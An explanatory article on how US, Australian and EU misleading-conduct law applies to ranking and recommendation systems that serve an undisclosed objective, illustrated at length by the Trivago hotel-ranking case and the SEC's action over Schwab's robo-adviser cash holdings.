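# Misleading-conduct law and AI systems that optimize an undisclosed objective

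## What the law forbids and what a regulator has to prove

Misleading-conduct law forbids businesses from giving their customers a false impression. Most developed economies have some version of it. The US Congress banned deceptive business practices in general terms in 1938, and regulators have since applied that ban to mouthwash, used cars and, more recently, software that ranks, recommends or answers questions. A business can usually break the law without meaning to deceive anyone.

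Suppose a website offers to find "the best broadband deal for you". It lists Plan A first, at $50 a month, and Plan B fifth, at $45 a month for the same speed. The site earns $80 from the provider when somebody signs up for Plan A and $10 for Plan B, and its ranking formula gives that commission more weight than price. Every price on the page is correct, but the customer forms a false belief about what the order of the list means and pays an extra $60 a year as a result. An Australian trial judge found against the hotel-comparison site Trivago over a very similar ranking, and the appeal judges agreed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020).

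### Objectives, chosen and learned

An objective is the quantity or goal that a system's design, instructions or training leads it to increase or pursue. For the broadband site, it is a mixture of commission and price. An objective is undisclosed when users have had no notice of it and would not reasonably expect it. A visitor to a car maker's showroom needs no notice that the sales staff will push that maker's cars, but a visitor to a comparison site that calls itself impartial does not expect it to push particular products. The divergence is the gap between the objective a business represents and the one its system actually serves.

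Somebody at the company chose the commission weighting as an objective, wrote it into the formula and could point to the line of code that contains it.

A learned objective arises through training. Engineers adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs score well on some measure. They choose the measure and the data, but they don't directly choose what the model learns from them. Suppose the broadband company replaces its formula with a model trained on five years of clicks to predict which plan a visitor will accept. In those years, the high-commission plans sat at the top of the page and so drew most of the clicks. The new model may go on favouring the providers that pay most, even though its data doesn't include commissions and nobody asked for this. The boundary between chosen and learned objectives isn't sharp, because training added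 the tilt toward high payers but the company chose acceptance as the measure, which users may not expect either.

Whether the objective was chosen or learned makes no difference to the customer who takes the overpriced plan, but it greatly affects what an investigator can find. A chosen objective usually leaves evidence in code, emails and contracts, while the only evidence of a learned one may be the model's behaviour.

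### Three versions of the rule

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", words that the FTC (2016) quoted in a policy statement on advertisements whose format disguises them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the agency that enforces the section. Its working definition of "deceptive" is older. In its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that distilled decades of decisions, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

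- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- materiality, meaning that the false impression is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

A practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if the typical consumer is not misled. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The agency looks at the overall impression, so fine print may not correct a misleading headline. It does not act against claims that mislead only through an outlandish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, or against "puffery", the obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. "The best deal for you" is close to puffery, but "the lowest price" is not.

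Australia's main rule is shorter and broader. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans conduct in trade or commerce that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to ..." (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Section 29 bans specific false representations, including those about price and about a service's performance, uses or benefits. Section 34 bans conduct "liable to mislead the public" about the nature, characteristics or suitability of services. Courts can impose civil penalties for breaches of sections 29 and 34 but not section 18, so a regulator that wants a penalty also has to plead one of the narrower sections.

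The High Court of Australia restated how courts apply section 18 in *Self Care v Allergan* (2023), a dispute over an anti-wrinkle cream. A court identifies the conduct precisely, works out what it conveyed to an ordinary and reasonable member of its audience, and asks whether conduct with that meaning had a tendency to lead people into error. In that case, the judges saw no meaningful difference between "misleading or deceptive" in section 18 and "false or misleading" in section 29.

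Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to cause that consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that even the decision to enter a shop counts, so the decision to click on a search result very probably does too. The UK kept the substance of this test after leaving the EU. The test is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions replaced the older British regulations in April 2025.

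| | US: section 5 | Australia: sections 18, 29, 34 | EU directive and UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counts | A consumer acting reasonably | An ordinary and reasonable member of the audience | The average consumer |
| Must the false impression be likely to affect a decision? | Yes | No separate requirement | Yes |
| Must the regulator show intent? | No | No | No |
| Must it show that somebody was in fact deceived? | No | No | No |
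| Must it show loss? | No | No | No |

Businesses often plead good faith, but they can be liable for misleading conduct in the US, Australia and the EU even if they did not intend to mislead. In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating undisclosed objectives in AI systems as a form of deception (FTC, 2026). *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) criticizes much of the proposal but accepts as well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. In Australia, an "honest mistake" is no defence under section 18, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Misleading or deceptive conduct* explains. In a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company that had given one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, the EU's Court of Justice held that misleading a single customer was enough and that the company's lack of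 intent made no difference.

Intent can still help a regulator that has evidence of it. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the seller intended it. It presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information. One candid email can therefore establish two of the three elements. The state of mind a court requires before imposing a penalty is a separate question.

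In the United States, the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted, the FTC need not show that a claim deceived any particular consumer, only that it was likely to mislead reasonable ones. The 1983 statement treats injury and materiality as the same concept, because injury is likely if customers would have chosen differently without the deception. Customers who sue for damages themselves, as they can in Australia, do have to prove what the conduct cost them.

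### How silence misleads

A business has no general duty to tell customers everything they might like to know. The 1983 statement is explicit that an omission can be lawful even if the information would have helped them. An omission is deceptive when the missing fact was needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading customers.

Two FTC cases from the 1970s show when a seller's silence is misleading. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold late-model used cars without revealing how previous users had treated them. The Commission held that a buyer who pays close to list price is likely to assume that the car has had no use that would seriously damage its value, and that the dealer's silence left this assumption in place. In *Leonard Porter*, the sellers offered unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the agency's lawyers argued that tourists would think Alaska Natives had made them.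 The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had produced evidence that buyers assumed this. Under the same rule, silence about a ranking formula misleads if it leaves uncorrected a belief that users hold about how the ranking works, and the regulator may have to prove that users hold that belief.

Under Australian law, "conduct" includes refusing to do something, and "refusing" includes refraining from doing it, but only "otherwise than inadvertently". Pure silence therefore counts only when it is deliberate. This is rarely an obstacle when the developer chose the objective. But a developer that does not know what its model learned can hardly have withheld it deliberately. In that case, a regulator would do better to rely on what the company said and displayed, because a half-truth is positive conduct regardless of what the company knew.

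The EU directive has the most direct provision. A trader misleads by omission if it leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice when that isn't apparent from the context. A recommendation that looks like advice but works as advertising fits this description closely. Newer rules go further and require many platforms to publish their main ranking criteria.

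### Four steps in a case

Whatever the jurisdiction, a case about an undisclosed objective comes down to four steps:

1. What the business represented.
2. What the system did.
3. Why it did so.
4. Whether the difference mattered to customers.

The representation is everything that a product's words, design and omissions together convey to an ordinary customer. Identifying it can decide a case. In *Self Care v Allergan*, a company sold a cream as an "instant Botox alternative". The cream's effect was noticeable for up to eight hours after application, while a Botox treatment lasts for up to four months. By the time the case reached the High Court, the company no longer disputed that it would have been false to claim the two lasted equally long. It still won, because the judges decided that its packaging and website had never made that claim. In the United States, the FTC may find an implied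 claim from the advertisement alone if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise, as Sayyed stresses, it needs outside evidence such as consumer surveys or testimony.

To prove what the system did, a regulator has to show how often it did it, because a single search that puts an expensive plan at the top proves very little. Ten thousand searches are strong evidence if they come from the period when the business was making the claim, since companies change both their slogans and their software.

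The third step is to establish what caused the ranking. An expert with access to the broadband site's formula could rerun the same searches with every commission set to zero. If Plan B then rises to the top, the commissions had kept it from ranking first.

The fourth step is materiality, where the law requires it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost. It has promised "special caution" with other implied claims, and may look for a survey, credible testimony, or proof that people pay more for the feature. The agency need not ask whether customers' preferences are sensible, for example if they would avoid a list shaped by commissions.

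Materiality is not a separate element of the three Australian sections. Parliament used the words "material particular" in a neighbouring section on home-business schemes, which suggests that it left them out of these three deliberately. Evidence of what customers cared about is still useful, because it bears on what an ordinary person would have understood.

### Why a regulator can often skip the third step

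A claim about results can be false regardless of what produced them. If the broadband site had promised "the lowest price", an investigator could run a thousand searches and compare the top plan's price with that of the cheapest equivalent each time. If the top plan cost more in 600 of them, the promise would be untrue, whether the cause was commission, a programming error or a price feed that somebody forgot to update. The regulator could then make its case from the other three steps.

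A regulator that can prove a claim about results was false does not have to establish why the model behaved as it did. This matters a great deal for learned objectives, because the reason for a trained model's behaviour may be the hardest thing to establish about it, even for its developer.

The shortcut is not always available. If the site had promised that its rankings were impartial or unaffected by commissions, the claim would be about the process, and the regulator could prove it false only by showing what drove the rankings. The same difficulty arises when nobody can say what the right result would have been. Sayyed gives the example of marriage advice, where many answers are defensible and no single one is "the best output". Since one slanted answer of that kind proves nothing, a regulator would need to show a pattern across many answers and then explain what caused it.

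A regulator has grounds to look for the reason for misleading conduct even when it does not strictly have to prove that reason. The obvious defence to bad search results is that they were a glitch, and proof of the objective defeats it. With that proof, the court also knows what the company would have to change.

### False claims about what a product can do

Most enforcement against AI companies has concerned claims about what their products can do, rather than undisclosed objectives. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, but did not allege that the software secretly favored its users' opponents. The case ended in January 2025 with an order against the company. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement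 Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) draws the same contrast between the agency's earlier AI initiatives, which largely concerned claims about capabilities, and its newer interest in undisclosed objectives.

Cases about exaggerated capability claims and cases about undisclosed objectives need different proof. A regulator can challenge an exaggerated claim by showing that the product performs worse than the seller said, or that the seller had no good grounds for the claim. American law helps with the second point, because an objective claim normally implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. In Australia, a representation about the future counts as misleading if the business lacked reasonable grounds, and the court assumes it had none unless someone brings evidence of them. A system with an undisclosed objective, however, may perform very well. The better the broadband site's formula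 worked, for example, the more its customers would overpay.

An error caused by the limits of the technology, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, is a capability problem and involves no hidden objective. Sayyed wants the FTC to keep and expand its proposal's distinction between such errors and outputs that a company has steered by design. Some facts will support both a capability theory and a hidden-objective theory. If a company advertises 95% accuracy and its system falls short because the designers put sales first, a regulator can prove the shortfall alone, which is easier but may leave the objective unexamined.

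### What each kind of evidence can prove

Few cases rest on one kind of evidence. The Federal Court of Australia recorded that the judges in Trivago had reports on the ranking algorithm, consumer behaviour and economics. In the table, a black-box test means feeding a system inputs and recording its outputs without access to its code, weights or training data.

| Evidence | What the business represented | What the system did | Why it did so | Whether it mattered |
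|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, screenshots, terms of service | Yes | No | No | Partly: US law presumes that express claims are material |
| Consumer surveys and behavioural experts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Code and stored data | No | Yes | Yes for a chosen objective, often not for a learned one | Partly: data can show what customers clicked and paid |
| Internal documents and advertiser contracts | Partly: they can show the intended message | Partly | Yes for a chosen objective | Partly: they can show what the seller thought customers cared about |
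| Black-box tests | No | Yes | Partly, if testers change one input at a time | Partly: they can measure a price difference |
| Testimony from insiders | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the witness knew of the objective | Partly |

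## Code and data examined by expert witnesses: the Trivago case

In 2018, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Trivago over how its Australian hotel-comparison site chose which price to show users. Experts for both sides examined the company's code and a sample of its data, and they agreed on nearly everything the ranking algorithm did. They disputed how much its choice depended on the price users would pay and how much on the money Trivago would receive.

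Justice Moshinsky (2020), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V*, held that Trivago had misled consumers between December 2016 and September 2019.

### The site and its promise

When a user searched for a hotel in Melbourne on particular dates, Trivago returned a list of hotels. Next to each hotel were room prices from online booking sites such as Expedia and Wotif. One price, which the court called the Top Position Offer, stood out in large green type with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button below. Three other prices appeared beside it in smaller type, and a "More Deals" button opened the rest. Clicking on a price took the user to the booking site, which handled the sale.

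Trivago charged users nothing. Most of its money came from booking sites, which paid a fee each time a user clicked one of their offers, whether or not the user booked. Each booking site bid an amount per click, and the Federal Court of Australia noted on appeal that Trivago told the booking sites a higher bid made a prominent place more likely. Trivago's website gave users no indication of these payments until October 2017, ten months into the period the case covered.

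In Trivago's television advertisements, a presenter explained that the same room could cost different amounts on different websites, and that Trivago would compare them all "to find your ideal hotel for the best price". One of these advertisements ran 10,933 times in nine months. Moshinsky took "best price" to mean the cheapest price, because the advertisements described different prices for the same room and gave viewers no other basis for comparison.

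Trivago admitted that it had misled people with these price claims, which it made during the first 17 months of the period. It contested the ACCC's other main allegation, which was based on the design of the page. The ACCC argued that the green price conveyed that the offer either was the cheapest for that hotel or had some other feature that made it more attractive than the rest. The judge agreed, relying on the size, colour and position of the text. He found some support in an email from a Trivago employee, who wrote that changing the font sizes or colours of prices had "a significant impact on user behaviour".

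The second half of that allegation mattered for users who spotted a lower price in small black type. They would know that the green offer wasn't the cheapest, but the judge thought many of them would still assume it was better in some other way, because Trivago had given it the best place on the page.

### How an offer reached the top

For each hotel, the algorithm gave every offer a "composite score" and put the offer with the highest score in the green position. The experts' account of the calculation can be set out in five steps:

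1. Take each booking site's price for the room and its bid per click.
2. Multiply the bid by a "priority modifier", a number that raised or lowered the bids of particular booking sites.
3. Multiply this adjusted bid by the predicted click rate, which is the share of users expected to click on the offer. The result, called "gain", was related to the revenue Trivago could expect from showing it.
4. Remove any offer whose bid or gain fell below a minimum.
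5. Combine the price, the bid, the modifier and several other inputs into the composite score.

The other inputs included the hotel's position in the search results, its average past price and its past click rate. The algorithm also used the lowest and highest price, adjusted bid and gain among the competing offers, probably to place each offer on a scale between the two extremes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three booking sites offer a room in the same hotel, and Trivago's minimum bid is $0.25.

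| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the room | $200 | $212 | $190 |
| Bid per click | $0.80 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Priority modifier | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted bid | $0.88 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Predicted click rate | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Gain per 1,000 displays | $52.80 | $75.00 | $7.00 |
| Does the bid meet the minimum? | Yes | Yes | No |

Site B charges the guest $12 more than Site A and is less likely to attract a click, but it has the higher gain because it pays Trivago nearly twice as much per click. The user never sees the offer from Site C, which has the cheapest room.

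Price counted directly toward the score alongside gain, so Site B would take the green position only if its advantage on the bid and gain outweighed Site A's advantage on price. The actual weights and minimum bid are confidential.

Part of the case required no statistics. Moshinsky held that the claim about finding the cheapest rate was misleading simply because the filter could keep the cheapest offer off the site altogether.

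The experts agreed that the formula took no account of breakfast, free cancellation, bed size or anything else about the room except its price.

### What the data showed

The ACCC's expert was Victor Bajanov of Quantium, a data analytics firm in Sydney. Trivago's was David Parkes, a professor in Harvard's engineering school. Trivago had supplied data for four Australian capital cities on 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018. The experts answered the same nine questions in a joint report, then gave evidence side by side in a courtroom closed to protect trade secrets.

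The experts agreed that the Top Position Offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings, a listing being the group of offers for one hotel on the dates searched. The gap was usually small. The top offer was the cheapest or within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, within 5% in 79.3% and within 10% in 88.7%. If the lowest price for a room was $200, a user who took the top offer would have overpaid by $2 or less in most listings, and by more than $20 in about one in nine.

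The top offer was not the cheapest in two-thirds of listings, which is a high failure rate for a claim about the cheapest price. Trivago could still fairly say that its algorithm usually found a good price, since Parkes calculated that the top offer was cheaper than the average offer in about 86.5% of listings.

When the top offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher bid than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time. That correlation alone would not establish that the bids put those offers on top, because booking sites with high bids might have had something else in common. But the experts knew the formula, so they could examine what caused the ranking. They agreed that the difference in bids explained the choice of a more expensive offer more than any other factor did. The next most common explanation, the priority modifier, was the leading factor in only 2% to 8% of listings, depending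 on the city and date. Parkes told the court that the role of the bids was clear without elaborate analysis. Only price and the bid had much effect on the score, so when an offer won despite a higher price, the bid was generally the reason.

The sample included offers that the filter had removed, without marking them, so the 66.8% figure partly compares the green price with prices that no user could have seen. That comparison is right for a claim about the cheapest available offer, but it overstates what a careful user could have discovered on the page. The sample also covered only three days out of nearly three years. Click records for the whole period later supported the same conclusion, with about 54% of the clicks on top offers going to one that was not the cheapest for that hotel.

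### Two measures of what mattered most

The ACCC alleged that Trivago had chosen its top offers based primarily on the bids. Trivago replied that price came first. Each side had an expert whose percentages supported its position.

Bajanov did not have the algorithm's weights when he began, so he reverse-engineered the composite score from the data. Price had the largest effect on the score, followed by the bid. To find out what separated the winning offer from the others, he then built a gradient boosting model, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules into one prediction. He trained it to predict which offer would take the green position and measured how much each input contributed to that prediction. The bid contributed between 52.9% and 59.2%, depending on the date, while price contributed at most 1%.

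Bajanov used a 100-metre race to explain why the two results differed. Age may be a good guide to how fast each person in a large group can run, but it is less useful for predicting who will win, because most of the group had no chance of winning. Similarly, price could account for large differences between offers that were never going to reach the top.

Parkes thought this use of the model was "critically flawed". He had the real weights, so he could change an offer's price or bid, recalculate the score and see whether a different offer won. On his figures, price had a relative importance of 45.5% to 60.0% and the bid 33.8% to 44.8%. The priority modifier accounted for the rest.

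Parkes compared the problem to renting an apartment in his neighbourhood. Rents there are about the same, because nobody visits an apartment that costs much more than the others. Somebody who studied which apartments were taken would find that natural light mattered and rent did not. It would be silly to conclude that tenants don't care about rent, since their concern about it keeps rents level. He argued that booking sites likewise had to match each other on price, so the bid acted as a tiebreaker.

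An invented formula shows how both experts could be right. Suppose the score is ten times the bid minus the price, both in dollars, and a hotel has five offers priced between $200 and $202 with bids between $0.50 and $2. Price differences can change the score by at most 2 points, while bid differences can change it by up to 15. The highest bidder will nearly always win, and a model trained on the outcomes will assign price almost no importance. But if the winner raises its price by $20, it loses 20 points and falls to last place, even though it is still the highest bidder.

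In their joint report, the experts accepted that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov's model measured what explained the actual outcomes, while Parkes's calculations measured what would have happened with different inputs.

Moshinsky called the bid's influence "very significant" without choosing between the experts. Even on the figures most favourable to Trivago, the bid was the second most important factor and had at least a third of the influence. This helped show that the page was misleading, because it had conveyed that the green offer was the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive. He also doubted that "tiebreaker" was the right word when the top offer cost substantially more than the cheapest.

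An undisclosed objective is easier to prove than the experts' argument might suggest if the regulator only has to show that it had a substantial effect. Trivago's algorithm pursued both low prices for users and revenue for itself, and there was no single correct figure for the share of each. A regulator that has to prove which objective mattered more will face an expert who reaches the opposite answer by an equally respectable method.

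If Trivago had promised only that price was the most important factor in its recommendations, however, Parkes's figures would have been a good defence.

### Whether a high bid signalled a better offer

Trivago argued that the bids helped users. A booking site pays for every click, so it will bid more if it expects a larger share of those clicks to become bookings, which may be because its offer is good. On this theory, the algorithm did not need separate data on breakfast or free cancellation, because the bids already reflected that information.

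Parkes tested part of the theory. On three days in July and August 2019, he searched the site for one-night stays in Adelaide, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. He found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest offer on display, and compared the two offers on five features: free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, payment at the hotel and free breakfast. In 87% of the listings, the two offers differed on something other than price. Where a difference was statistically significant, it favoured the top offer.

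Bajanov accepted Parkes's statistics but not his explanation that better offers had caused higher bids, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. Moshinsky agreed and found two further gaps in the analysis. Parkes had not put a value on features such as a free breakfast, so nobody could tell whether they were worth the extra money. He had also compared the top offers only with others that had passed the filter, although the ones that failed it might have been better.

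Patrick Smith, an economist who also gave evidence for Trivago, supported the theory on general principles. He said that a bid should reflect the chance that a click leads to a booking, the booking site's profit margin, and the prospect that the customer will return directly to the site next time. The judge accepted that bids would follow expected profit, but saw no reason to presume that the booking site expecting the most profit usually had the best offer. Smith had not checked this against any data. His second factor points to the weakness in the argument, since a booking site with a high margin can afford a high bid without giving the guest a better offer.

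Parkes's results still deserve some weight. They suggest that many of the more expensive offers came with something extra, which makes the 66.8% figure look a little less damning. But if the two offers differed in 87% of the pairs, then in the other 13% they matched on every feature he recorded, and the user who took the green offer paid more without any visible benefit.

### What users understood

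The ACCC called Robert Slonim, an economist at the University of Sydney, to help show what the page conveyed to ordinary users. He described how people choose hotels for leisure travel. Many are "satisficers", he said, who accept the first option that meets their basic needs and seems good enough. He added that decades of research contradict the textbook picture of a consumer who weighs every option.

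He gave two main reasons for this. The first is present bias. People cut the search short because it takes effort now, while they enjoy a better room only later. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Once the green offer is the point of comparison, a price $20 higher counts against an alternative more than a price $20 lower counts in its favor. Most alternatives are worse in at least one respect, and users give that respect too much weight.

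Trivago also displayed a higher price in red above many of the green ones, and crossed it out until November 2018. Slonim explained that the red price worked as a decoy, making the green price look like a bargain. The red price was often more than $100 higher, and was sometimes for a more expensive type of room. The judge found this comparison misleading as well, and Trivago had admitted that it was misleading for the period in which the red price was crossed out on its main results page.

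Trivago objected to Slonim's whole report, calling it a set of personal impressions. Moshinsky admitted the parts that applied published research to the site and excluded those in which Slonim had not explained how his expertise led to his opinion. Moshinsky observed that a judge who has used such websites does not necessarily know how consumers in general behave on them.

Evidence of this kind has a weakness: it describes people in general, not the users of a particular page. Trivago's own figures, which it supplied in answer to a compulsory request for information, helped to address this. In the 13 months to early January 2018, users clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions, but the "More Deals" panel appeared in only 4.7 million and led to a click in 1.4 million. The figures show that few users looked any further, but not what users believed, since people might click on a green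 price because they like it.

Parkes cited a study in which the average hotel buyer spent 191.4 minutes on research and visited 34 websites before booking. The judge doubted that many people spent nearly that long on Trivago, because its advertisements had promised to save them that effort.

On appeal, the Federal Court of Australia said that ordinary users of search systems know that nobody intervenes between their query and the results, and that they expect the most relevant result to come first. The court therefore rejected Trivago's argument that a top offer was merely its opinion about which deal was best. Users expected an objective assessment that responded to their search, and they would never have guessed that a booking site's payment affected it. On this reasoning, the order of a list can amount to a representation about how the list was made, even without any text on the page to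 that effect.

### The hover-over text

Trivago also argued that it had disclosed the payments. From October 2017, users who hovered over a small information button could read that the ranking took several factors into account, including "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". A shorter version followed in January 2018. In October 2018 Trivago added a link to a page about how the site worked, and in April 2019 it placed the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button.

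Moshinsky found all of these inadequate. Many users would never have moved the cursor to the right spot. The pop-up text told those who did that somebody received "compensation", but not that Trivago received it or that it was a fee for each click. The explanatory page listed compensation last, after several more innocent factors, and did not disclose that low bids could remove an offer from the site. It also said that factors other than price made offers "attractive and relevant to you". The judge thought this may have reinforced the false impression by suggesting that a more expensive offer must be better in some way.

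Trivago argued that the judge had asked for too much, because it had no duty to explain its bidding system and only had to dispel the idea that the green offer was always the cheapest or the best. The appeal judges said it was difficult to see how Trivago could have done that without saying more about the bids. They also found it "difficult to escape the conclusion" that Trivago had chosen unclear language to avoid telling consumers how important the bids were.

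The ACCC also alleged that Trivago led people to believe that its comparison was impartial, objective and transparent, and it succeeded only in part. The judge accepted the allegation for the period up to 2 July 2018, when the television advertisements stopped. After that date he found too little evidence that the site conveyed impartiality, although the algorithm was still using the bids. Whether optimizing an undisclosed objective is misleading can therefore depend on what the company is telling people at the time.

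### The burden of proof and the missing witnesses

Trivago argued on appeal that the trial judge had reversed the burden of proof, which lay with the ACCC. It said the ACCC had failed to prove its allegations that no other attractive feature explained Trivago's choices and that the bids were the primary factor. Trivago noted that both experts agreed price had the largest effect on the composite score, and argued that the judge had dismissed Parkes's evidence about quality as unproven when the ACCC had to disprove it. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal and described the trial judge's conclusion as "substantially correct".

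The trial judge had inferred this from how the algorithm worked. It did not use the features of a room, and it gave considerable weight to a payment, so in at least some of the cases where the top offer was not the cheapest, that offer was not better in any other way either. He did not have to find that this was true of every more expensive offer, or work out how many it was true of.

Trivago therefore needed evidence of its own, but it called none of its officers or employees at the trial. The effect was clearest for the priority modifier, which depended heavily on a "landing page score". Trivago had told booking sites and the ACCC that the score measured the quality of a booking site's web page. If that was true, the adjustment to the bids gave users some benefit. But neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, and Parkes conceded that his view of it depended on what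 Trivago had said. Moshinsky refused to assume that the score worked as described without evidence from somebody who knew, and he added that a good web page is not the same as a good hotel room.

A company can choose to call no witnesses, and it may have good reasons to keep its engineers from being cross-examined. But outside experts can explain only the parts of a system they have seen. If the company wants the court to count a component they have not seen in its favor, someone who worked on that component will probably have to testify.

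### The penalty

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago proposed no more than A$15 million. Moshinsky (2022) set it at A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*. Of this, A$30.6 million was for the first 17 months, when Trivago was making its most misleading price claims.

By then the parties had agreed on figures for the whole period. Users had clicked on offers about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks were on a top offer. About 57 million clicks were on a top offer that was not the cheapest. To estimate the loss, the parties compared what people had paid for rooms booked through these clicks with the cheapest price for the same hotel at the time. The difference was about A$37 million, or A$30 million after allowing for cancelled bookings, and Trivago had not compensated anyone.

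The loss to each person was small. Among the booking sites that shared their data with Trivago, about 3% of clicks led to a booking. If the rate was the same at the other sites, the average overpayment was a little more than A$20 a booking before accounting for cancellations, which few guests would notice and hardly any would sue over.

The A$30 million is approximate. Trivago had no complete record of what each offer included, so the estimate treats the whole price difference as a loss, even where the guest received a free breakfast or a larger bed. The judge inferred that nearly all of these users would have picked the cheapest offer if they had known about it. Parkes's searches suggest the true number was somewhat lower.

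Trivago's gain could also be measured in more than one way. It earned about A$92 million from clicks on the more expensive top offers, at least A$53 million more than it would have earned if the same users had clicked on the cheapest ones. The extra revenue was larger than the users' loss because booking sites paid for every click, including the great majority that did not lead to a booking. Trivago preferred to measure its gain by profit. At its Australian margin of 3.25%, it had made only A$1.7 million from the extra revenue.

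Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the ACCC's solicitors, later explained their answer to this in *civil penalties can come at a premium*. Trivago's profit was low mainly because it had spent so much on advertising, which the court had found seriously misleading. Moshinsky treated both revenue and profit as relevant. He acknowledged that the penalty was many times the profit, but thought that a penalty of A$15 million would look like "an acceptable cost of doing business".

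He also restrained Trivago for five years from representing that a top offer is the cheapest or the most attractive when it is not. The order does not prohibit Trivago from using bids in its ranking. Trivago can comply by changing the algorithm or what it tells people.

The judge made only limited findings about Trivago's state of mind. He found that the company had designed its website, advertisements and algorithm intentionally, meaning that none of them was an accident, so the weight on the bids was a chosen objective. The ACCC wanted broader findings, but he considered them unnecessary and doubted that the evidence would support them. He also could not reach a conclusion about the role of senior managers. The experts established how the algorithm worked and what it did to prices, but their evidence could not show who had approved it or what those people expected users to believe.

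## Internal documents and records of changes to the algorithm

The people who build a commercial system usually write to each other about what they want it to do. They forecast its revenue, report on experiments, ask for approval and record the reason for each change to the code. A regulator that obtains these documents can learn why the system behaves as it does and what its designers expected to gain, which the experts in Trivago could not tell the judge.

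Output data alone are rarely enough to answer that question, because different objectives can produce the same outputs. Suppose the broadband site puts Plan A first in 900 out of 1,000 searches. The commission would explain this, but so would a low cancellation rate or good customer service, if the ranking counts those things. An email in which a manager asks the engineers to move Plan A up because it pays an $80 commission would make the innocent explanations unlikely.

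Records of changes let an investigator compare the system with earlier versions. Programmers normally keep their code in a version-control system, which stores the author, date and content of every change. If Plan A ranked fourth until 3 March and first from 4 March, the investigator can look up what the engineers changed that night and check whether the plan's price changed too. Many companies also test a new ranking on a fraction of their users before giving it to everyone. The report on such a test includes the measure of success, so if the team judged the ranking by gross profit per search, the report records that objective.

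### Schwab's cash allocations

In March 2015, the US brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The software recommended a mix of investments to suit a client's goals and tolerance for risk, then rebalanced it automatically as markets moved. Schwab charged no advisory fee. The law firm Seward & Kissel explained that Schwab instead held a fixed percentage of each account in cash and deposited that cash at its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

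Schwab's official disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and said the service would seek "optimal return[s]", according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The commission, which regulates investment advisers, found that Schwab had instead pre-set the cash holdings, which ranged from 6% to 29.4% of a portfolio, so that the bank would earn at least a minimum amount of revenue.

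A company can derive a cash allocation from a revenue target without considering the client. Suppose the bank keeps two cents a year on each dollar of deposits, and the company wants the service to earn at least 0.24% of all the money it manages. The service must then hold 12% of that money in cash (0.24% divided by 2%). If interest rates move and the bank's margin shrinks to one and a half cents, the cash share must rise to 16% to meet the same target, even though the client's age, savings and plans have not changed.

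These invented figures show what the arrangement could cost a client with $50,000 in an account that holds 12% in cash:

| | Interest rate or return | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest the bank earns by lending out the client's $6,000 | 2.5% | $150 |
| Interest the bank pays the client | 0.5% | $30 |
| What the bank keeps | 2% | $120 |
| What the $6,000 would have earned in other investments | 4% | $240 |
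| What the client gives up | 3.5% | $210 |

The client pays no fee but ends the year $210 worse off, which is 0.42% of the whole account. At the same rates, the loss would be $105 with 6% in cash and about $515 with 29.4%. The last figure is probably too high, because a cautious client would have put the money in something safer that returned less than 4%.

Cash also has a benefit that the table leaves out. If the other investments had lost 5% that year, the client would have been $330 better off with the cash. A fair comparison therefore has to cover good and bad markets and use portfolios with the same risk. Schwab had made such a comparison, and its data indicated that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. The SEC said Schwab did not tell clients this.

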